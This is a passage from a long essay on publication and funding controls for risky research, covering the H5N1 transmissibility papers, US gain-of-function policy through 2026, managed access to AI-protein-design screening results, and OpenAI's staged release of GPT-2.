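This is good evidence that a paper alone would not have let an amateur make the virus. It is less reassuring about a well-equipped state laboratory, or about competent scientists who repeat the work without proper precautions. The difficulty of repeating the experiment lowers the risks of publication more than the benefits, because a surveillance laboratory can compare a new sample with a list of known mutations without doing the experiment itself.

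### Disputes over the benefits and the decision-makers

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the NSABB who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, doubted that it would improve surveillance. Experts from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and other bodies had told him that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in affected countries without major new resources. The six dissenters added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Mutations selected in a laboratory might also differ from those that arose in nature, and could distract people from more important ones. The majority wrote only that the data "may" help and that the idea needed more research.

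Osterholm also thought that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the centre Osterholm directed, summarises his leaked letter. He objected that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, and so had an interest in the board's decision. He called the classified briefing "useless", partly because it ignored the risk from careless scientists. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a further, unpublished result that raised the same questions. Osterholm thought the board had only postponed the problem until the next manuscript.

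Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that he had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had not commented on it. She also said that the NSABB's own members were there to give impartial technical advice, and that people with experience of H5N1 surveillance had attended.

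The voting record is some evidence that the process was not rigged, because the same board had unanimously opposed NIH-funded researchers three months earlier. Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. But NIH had a conflict of interest even if everyone acted in good faith. It had paid for the research and organised the board's meetings, and the director of the institute that awarded the grants took part in the debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, proposed replacing the NSABB with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget. Under this proposal, the agency that had funded a study would have only a limited part in discussing it, since it had already judged the work worth paying for.

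Ehrlich thought secrecy had damaged the process as well. The members had promised confidentiality, so they could not correct inaccurate leaks or answer critics who had not read the papers.

### The Dutch export licence

The debate in Washington had surprised the Dutch government, which wanted a say over research done in Rotterdam. Export control was the only legal instrument it could find. European rules require a licence to send certain pathogens, or detailed information about producing them, outside the European Union. The Netherlands had agreed to such controls to stop the spread of biological weapons, and now it applied them to a manuscript bound for an American journal. Fouchier's employer needed a licence even for experts to discuss the details at the WHO's closed meeting in Geneva, and the government granted it under strict conditions.

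Many scientists called this censorship. The European rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified, although he had also said it was meant to help prevent bird flu and develop vaccines. He at first refused to apply for a licence to publish, but gave in under protest, facing up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without one.

The Dutch government consulted thirty experts in The Hague on 23 April 2012, this time including specialists in security and weapons control. Four days later Henk Bleker, the responsible state secretary, granted the licence. Bleker (2012) told parliament that he had considered the NSABB's advice and the American government's decision to follow it. The Dutch review was therefore not fully independent of the American one, although the Dutch government had more power than the NSABB to stop the paper.

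The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists did not need such licences. A district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. The judges reasoned that the medical center had nothing to sue over because it had received its licence.

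Like the American lawsuits over encryption, the case ended without a ruling on the main question. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch biosecurity code, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed scientists still needed a licence. A researcher who wanted a ruling would have to challenge the requirement before applying, and would risk a long delay in publishing the paper. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult from the start of a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

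Fouchier's next paper on the subject appeared in *Cell* in 2014. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye noticed a statement in its acknowledgements that NIH had not funded the work, and warned that scientists might avoid American money if accepting it could prevent them from publishing. One acknowledgement does not establish his motive, but NIH, like the NSA before it, had less influence over researchers who did not need its money.

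### Managed access through IBBIS

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025 under the kind of arrangement that the NSABB had asked for in 2012. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so that they can refuse to make the DNA for a toxin. The researchers, working mainly at Microsoft, used AI tools to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins. The new versions had unfamiliar sequences but might still work, and screening software missed many of them. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they could only estimate which ones would be harmful.

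The researchers followed the practice of coordinated disclosure from computer security. In 2023 they privately told screening companies and government officials about the weakness, then helped develop and test patches. The patched software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The published paper describes the problem and the repair but omits the sequences and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material.

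In the request process described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. The authors sorted the data and code into tiers by potential harm, so a person who needs only a low-risk summary need not receive the most dangerous files. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

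The restrictions have no fixed end date. IBBIS can lift them when the information no longer poses a risk, and the plan provides for a successor if the organisation closes. Microsoft reportedly gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the service, since the costs of checking applicants and storing files continue long after a study's grant has run out. This means that a company whose researchers wrote the paper is paying the body that controls access to it, although the expert committee makes the decisions.

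The system provides much of what was missing when redaction failed in 2012, but Wittmann and colleagues had an easier problem. The users who needed their data most urgently were a fairly small number of screening companies, which had received the patches before publication. The flu data would have had to reach public laboratories in many countries, some of which already suspected the United States of withholding benefits from them. Wittmann and colleagues had also asked for the restrictions, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had accepted redaction under protest. IBBIS has no legal power to stop authors who want to publish everything.

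As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published figures on how many people have asked IBBIS for the material, how many the committee has refused, or how long it takes to decide. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a scientist with a good reason but no well-known employer would get the files.

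## Limits on funding gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

IBBIS controls access to existing results. After redaction failed in 2012, critics of the bird flu experiments wanted the government to step in earlier, when scientists applied for funding. A virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone publishes the research. Officials also have more power over funding than over publication, because American law gives scientists wide freedom to publish unclassified research but no right to a grant.

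In February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their own moratorium, Yandell reported new federal rules for work on H5N1 and other agents in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The health department would fund experiments that made H5N1 spread through the air between mammals only if they met certain conditions, including that the virus could plausibly evolve in nature and that no safer method could answer the question.

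A funding rule has to define in advance which experiments it covers, and that definition became the main point of dispute. Even vaccine makers give viruses new abilities when they adapt flu strains to grow well in eggs. A definition that covers every gain of function would stop much harmless work, while one limited to viruses that could cause a pandemic requires someone to predict what an altered virus will do in people.

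### The accidents of 2014 and the two camps

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. These accidents undermined the assurance that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes, though none of them involved gain-of-function experiments.

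That month scientists and public health experts met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and formed the Cambridge Working Group, whose best-known member was the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. The group wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer methods. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose founders included Fouchier and Kawaoka, soon answered that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely, that regulation was already extensive, and that the work was essential for understanding and treating disease. Both groups asked for a meeting to settle the matter, and each collected hundreds of signatures.

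Researchers disagreed most about the probability of an accident. In 2014, Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby published an estimate in *mBio*. American high-containment laboratories had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak. This gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked on a virulent, transmissible flu virus. Since such a pandemic could kill many millions of people, they put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

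Fouchier replied that general figures did not apply to his laboratory, where staff were vaccinated, worked with sealed equipment and faced quarantine after an exposure. Allowing for these safeguards, he estimated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby, once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as high.

Fouchier was right that averages from other laboratories may overstate the danger in a very careful one. But multiplying the effects of several safeguards is reliable only if they fail independently. In the CDC's flu accident, the recipients of the contaminated virus thought it was a mild strain, so a single mistake made several precautions less likely to work.

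### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make certain viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The viruses were influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, which are severe respiratory diseases. The White House also asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still test natural viruses, and agencies could make exceptions for urgent public health or security needs.

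Francis Collins, who directed NIH, later said the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had let 10 of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Even this narrow definition caused trouble for the MERS work. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so to test vaccines and drugs, scientists were adapting the virus to make mice ill. The adapted virus was more harmful to a mammal, as the definition required, but nobody was trying to make it more dangerous to people.

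The government paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million to study the risks and benefits. Gryphon's report, of more than 1,000 pages, did not settle the dispute between Fouchier and Lipsitch. The firm had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate an absolute probability reliably, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. In May 2016 the NSABB, which had overseen the study, concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review.

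The pause ended in December 2017. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would get an extra review before NIH decided whether to fund them.

### Three reviews in five years

The new system, P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), applied to experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen. To qualify, a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause severe illness or death. Vaccine development and surveillance were exempt. NIH institutes referred proposals they thought met the definition to a committee in the health department, which weighed the risks and benefits and advised the institute.

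Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the principles were reasonable but the review process could be stronger. The committee saw only the projects that the funding institutes chose to send, and it had reviewed three by January 2023, when Congress's auditors examined the system. The auditors criticised the health department for giving no standard for what scientists could "reasonably" anticipate.

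The committee also worked in private. In February 2019 *Science* revealed that the committee had approved bird flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, the two scientists whose papers had started the dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the public could not see who had reviewed the work or why the reviewers thought it was worth the risk. Officials replied that the reviews discussed unfunded proposals and scientists' confidential ideas. That justified withholding some details, but the secrecy also left NIH with little public evidence to offer when people later accused it of hiding something.

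### COVID-19 and the collapse of trust

After the pandemic began, the argument about experiments became tied to the argument about where the virus came from. Some people suspected an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, while many virologists thought the evidence pointed to infected animals at a market. The origin is still disputed. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022) quotes Lipsitch as saying that "it's no longer abstract to think about the destruction" a new virus can cause.

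NIH had paid for research in Wuhan through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. The researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses to see whether the resulting viruses could infect human cells. In 2016, NIH staff decided that the funding pause did not cover this work. In a later experiment, mice with a human receptor became sicker when infected with one of the combined viruses. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this result immediately, and EcoHealth said it had. The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source, but that did not rule out an accident with another virus.

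In May 2021 Anthony Fauci, whose institute had awarded the grant, told Senator Rand Paul that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. Paul accused him of lying. Fauci was using the narrow official definition, which excluded the work because nobody had shown that the original bat viruses could infect people. Paul was using the term in its ordinary sense. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House committee that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term. The official definition had been written to exempt harmless experiments from review, but it now looked to many people like an evasion.

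The pandemic also exposed a gap in P3CO. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out that COVID-19 killed a small proportion of those infected but spread so widely that it devastated the world. A committee that looked only for highly lethal viruses might therefore never see an experiment that produced something similar. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), the NSABB had begun discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside so that members could work on the pandemic. It proposed a wider definition three years later.

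Another dispute arose in October 2022 over a Boston University experiment that put the spike protein of the omicron variant onto the original pandemic virus. The combined virus killed 80% of the infected mice, whereas omicron killed none and the original virus killed all of them. People therefore disagreed about whether the combined virus had gained function. NIH officials said the university should have consulted them. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself.

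### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

The Biden administration published new rules in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) explained that work on the COVID-19 pandemic's lessons and concern about the Wuhan studies had prompted the rules, and that more experiments would need special review than before. But the rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year that had alarmed many scientists. They also dropped "gain of function" as too vague and referred instead to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

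The 2024 policy was the closest the two sides came to a compromise, but it never took effect. Institutions had a year to prepare for it, until 6 May 2025, according to NIH's *News & Announcements*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH's *Implementation Update* of 7 May withdrew the agency's instructions for the 2024 policy and barred new applications for such research. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while other experts worried that its wording would cover studies with low risks and high benefits.

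NIH then had to decide which existing projects the order covered. Staff at Fauci's former institute drew up a list and removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered a pause for everything on the original list. In a public statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because the order left the final decision to a later process. This was a defensible reading of the order, but it meant that the scientists who knew the projects best could not quickly exempt the harmless ones.

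Many of the paused projects studied tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards in July 2025, and said that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. A 2026 report in *Science*, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), put the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. The disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider it a pandemic threat. But the order covered experiments that make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, and tuberculosis researchers often study how that resistance arises. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

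ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, led a protest letter that month. The society argued that the suspended research was already under close scrutiny and that stopping it would slow the development of treatments and diagnostic tests.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement arrived almost a year late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

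1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
2. weakening useful immunity or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

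The experiment must also be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or large losses to farming. An information hazard can also count. Earlier American rules mostly relied on lists of pathogens or on judgments about pandemic potential. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new approach as based on the research's potential consequences. This approach can apply to any microbe or toxin that harms a living thing, including those that cause crop diseases.

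A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers experiments that might produce one of these outcomes. Experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, not just a remote technical possibility. Such work can receive funding after review by a single federal board of officials and outside experts, whose fields range from molecular biology to law enforcement. The government must publish the members' names, and members may not have conflicts of interest. The board normally has 90 days to consider a proposal, or 30 in an emergency. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules did not apply to their work.

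Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer evaluate their own work. That addresses the central complaint about P3CO, that the funder decided which projects to refer for review. But the change is limited, because funding agencies set up the board and it only makes a recommendation to the agency that wants to fund the project.

Researchers must stop an experiment at once and notify their agency within 24 hours if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's. Grant recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to payment, which exposes them to triple damages under the False Claims Act for false statements.

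The policy mentions mirror life only in footnotes, which place "creation of mirror organisms" under the first outcome. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that it could spread through ecosystems without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create one, but other scientists think a ban is premature. The policy does not mention mirror-image molecules, which some researchers want to use as drugs, so work on those can presumably continue unless it leads towards a living organism.

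The ban does not directly forbid dangerous research paid for with private money, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new law. An institution that receives no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring the advice may hurt its chances of a grant later. A university that does receive federal funds must look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it each year. Officials would therefore learn of a case like Boston University's from an annual report, possibly after the experiment had ended.

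Purely computational research is exempt as well, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's lists of concern. A researcher may use federal money to design a dangerous virus on a computer, but the funding rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than ban funding for it. The policy has one short passage on publication, the subject of the original dispute, and it suggests that journals consider stricter review.

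### After the November deadline

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to be implemented in mid-November. The review board was due by 18 October, 90 days after 20 July, and agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed instructions. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told researchers to wait for NIH's guidance and said flagged projects remained paused. Nobody appears to have announced the review board either.

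The delay matters most to the people whose work has already stopped. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends once both the instructions and the board exist, and reviewers can then consider the flagged projects one at a time. Even a tuberculosis researcher who dislikes the ban may therefore want the government to implement it quickly.

Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said that the ways officials could carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His comments appeared in a *Science* report excerpted in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. For example, a footnote to the ban calls for weighing possible medical benefits against possible harm to society but gives no method for doing so. A lenient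 official could use it to approve a risky flu experiment because the work might lead to a vaccine, while a strict one could reject a routine study of drug resistance.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. She argued that scientists often do an experiment because they cannot predict the result, so they may not know in advance whether it falls under the ban. The halt-and-report rule partly addresses this problem by letting researchers begin an experiment and requiring them to stop if something unexpected happens. But a researcher who fails to recognise the danger can still lose funding for years, which gives cautious people a reason to choose another subject.

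ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. He told CIDRAP that the government should fund safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps doctors detect and treat disease. Supporters can point out that the policy explicitly permits developing vaccines and other medical countermeasures. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented the ban as a way to protect American lives from research with substantial risks. Training also does little to answer the Cambridge Working Group's original objection that even good laboratories have accidents, and that for a few viruses a single accident could be catastrophic. That objection is strong for transmissible flu but much weaker for tuberculosis.

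NIH has also restricted research that doesn't involve altering viruses. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred its scientists from looking for new viruses in wildlife, and that researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

### Why politicians took over

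The rules that sounded most careful had the least effect. P3CO lasted more than seven years, longer than any of the others, but it handled so few projects that hardly any scientist had a reason to fight it. The pauses of 2014 and 2025 stopped far more work because they applied to whole categories of research before anyone had examined the individual projects. Officials soon began making exceptions to the 2014 pause, but in 2025 NIH's leadership blocked its own staff from doing much the same.

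Scientists had a chance to settle the matter themselves between 2014 and 2019. They had a commissioned study, an advisory board and broad agreement that most gain-of-function research was harmless, but they lacked a decision-maker both camps trusted. NIH funded the experiments, chose which ones to refer and kept the reviews private, so even a sound decision looked self-interested to critics. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for openness in 2019, before the pandemic, when it would have been relatively easy for NIH to grant.

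COVID-19 then gave the public a direct interest in laboratory safety, and people split along party lines over the virus's origin. COSSA's *NIH Suspends Gain of Function Research* describes how gain-of-function research became a point of contention for many Republicans in Congress. The day after the 2026 policy came out, Fauci repeatedly invoked his constitutional right not to answer questions before a Republican-led Senate committee, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

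The takeover was easy because the limits were imposed through funding. Scientists had accepted since 2013 that the government could attach safety conditions to its grants, and a president can change those conditions without persuading Congress or the researchers. The next president can change them again just as quickly. A law would be harder to reverse and could cover private laboratories, but Congress had not passed one by late 2026.

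## GPT-2 and the search for publication norms in machine learning

Machine learning had its first big public dispute about withholding a result in February 2019. NIH could halt a virologist's experiment because it funded the work, but nobody had similar power over machine learning at the time.

Machine-learning researchers usually posted their papers on free preprint servers, often before peer review, and many shared their code too. Rivals could then rebuild a new system within weeks or months. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, writes that early leaders of the field created this norm of openness on purpose. Researchers were ready to defend it, and Whittlestone and Ovadya mention the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that charged its readers.

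Conferences mattered more than journals, but they could only reject a paper, not remove it from the internet. Governments had little leverage through grants either, because companies did so much of the work. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) classified the 1,898 papers that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted in 2020 and found that about 39% had at least one author from industry.

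A few people had already begun to question the habit of publishing everything. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University proposed that researchers publish potentially harmful work along with a discussion of technologies or policies that could limit the harm. Jack Clark of the AI laboratory OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought researchers should sometimes withhold such work. Scharre gave the example of a finding that is difficult to discover but easy to reproduce.

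### The staged release

OpenAI, then a non-profit organisation, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. After training on eight million web pages, it could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs, and on familiar topics the result made sense about half the time. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

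OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

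In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters and offered the two largest versions to selected partners for study. The 774-million-parameter version followed in August and the full model in November. OpenAI planned to look for signs of harm at each stage before releasing the next version.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for the three larger versions. It cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

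That gain of 0.19 points is weak evidence either way. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers surveyed people about the three versions on three different dates, with 125 people per treatment in the first stage, so differences between respondents could account for some of the gain. The reasoning could also miss a large change, because each step can look small when a developer compares a version only with the one it has just released. That weakness would matter more for a dangerous model.

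Detecting machine-written text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies both kinds with 95% accuracy. It will catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 genuine ones, so about five in six of the articles it flags will be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would wrongly flag about 10.

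OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" during the nine-month staged release, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it admitted that it could not see every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. No one can tell from this record whether the staged release prevented misuse or whether few people wanted to misuse GPT-2 in the first place.

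Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased version secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer first offered it only through a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later.

### Critics and defenders

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Crootof reports that some accused it of fear-mongering to get attention and suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton thought that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, was more measured. It argued for release because that side of the debate had received little careful attention, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI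 had decided wrongly.

The critics had a good point about the threat, since people had been writing spam and fake news by hand for years. GPT-2 was also a poor match for Scharre's example, because it was not hard to discover. It was a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, with more than ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, so other groups knew the main idea and lacked only the computing power and some engineering details.

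Withholding the model also made it harder for academics to check OpenAI's results or study the model's flaws. Crootof notes that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones. Sharing the model with partners reduced this problem, but OpenAI still chose the partners. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. The proposal does not appear to have led to such a board.

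The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

The defenders' better argument held even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. OpenAI said that the field would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, and a fairly harmless model gave it a chance to practise. But people who decide the first warning was a false alarm may ignore the next one.

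Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the largest version of Grover, a similar model that wrote and detected fake news. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model, saying that others had already released models of that size.

### Two replications

Connor Leahy, a student, trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters using free computing time from Google. In June 2019 he said that he would release it on 1 July and asked readers to persuade him otherwise. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy still doubted that GPT-2 was a serious threat, but he came to think that somebody would one day build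 something dangerous, and that researchers should by then be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

His copy was much worse than the original. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but did not know all the details of GPT-2's training. In an *Addendum* he compared the two models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He therefore withheld very little by not releasing it, and he called his restraint mostly symbolic.

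By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model, but within days one did. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that two master's students at Brown University with no language-modelling experience had reproduced many of the results with about $50,000 of cloud computing donated by Google. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They had started from Grover's published code and hardly needed to change its settings. Grover's developers, who were following OpenAI's example, seem to have supplied the kind of engineering detail that Leahy lacked.

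Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen thought release was reasonable because many others could do the same, and because large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by such models. They had also tried several times to ask OpenAI about details of its evaluation, without success, which lends some support to the complaint about reproducibility. They also published their version of the training data, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

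OpenAI had gained about six months. This is close to what the unilateralist's curse predicts. Leahy avoided the curse by publishing his reasons first and listening to the replies. But nobody could make the Brown students do the same, and they faced no penalty.

The delay looks even smaller in hindsight. By May 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). That year Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He thought that well-founded forecasts of harm from AI do come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when the harm will come, how widespread it will be and how severe. That makes it harder to justify withholding a model in advance, because the case for doing so depends on all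 three predictions.

### The Partnership on AI project

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and campaign groups, held a dinner with OpenAI soon after the GPT-2 announcement and then began a project on publication norms. In 2021 it published six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

The Partnership on AI explains on its project page why coordinated disclosure is hard to copy from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but a researcher who learns to make realistic fake videos has nobody obvious to tell, because the weakness is in human eyesight. (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a related argument in 2020.) The researcher could warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be building one, so somebody would have to check those claims.

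The project listed more release options than OpenAI had used. A group could announce a release date in advance, or wait until a competitor was about to publish. To keep the credit for a delayed paper, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, which would later prove that the paper had already existed. The physicists of 1940 had relied on journals to print the original date.

The Partnership on AI also described how a cautious group could lose out. A competitor might use the delay to launch a similar system with no safeguards, or a conference might reject the paper because it required authors to share all their data. A company might also claim to be acting responsibly when it only wanted to protect its intellectual property. Solving these problems would require an agreement binding several organisations, but the project could only give advice. In 2023 the Partnership on AI issued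 guidance on deploying large models safely, mainly for the companies that build them. As of 2026 its advice on publication remains voluntary.

### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

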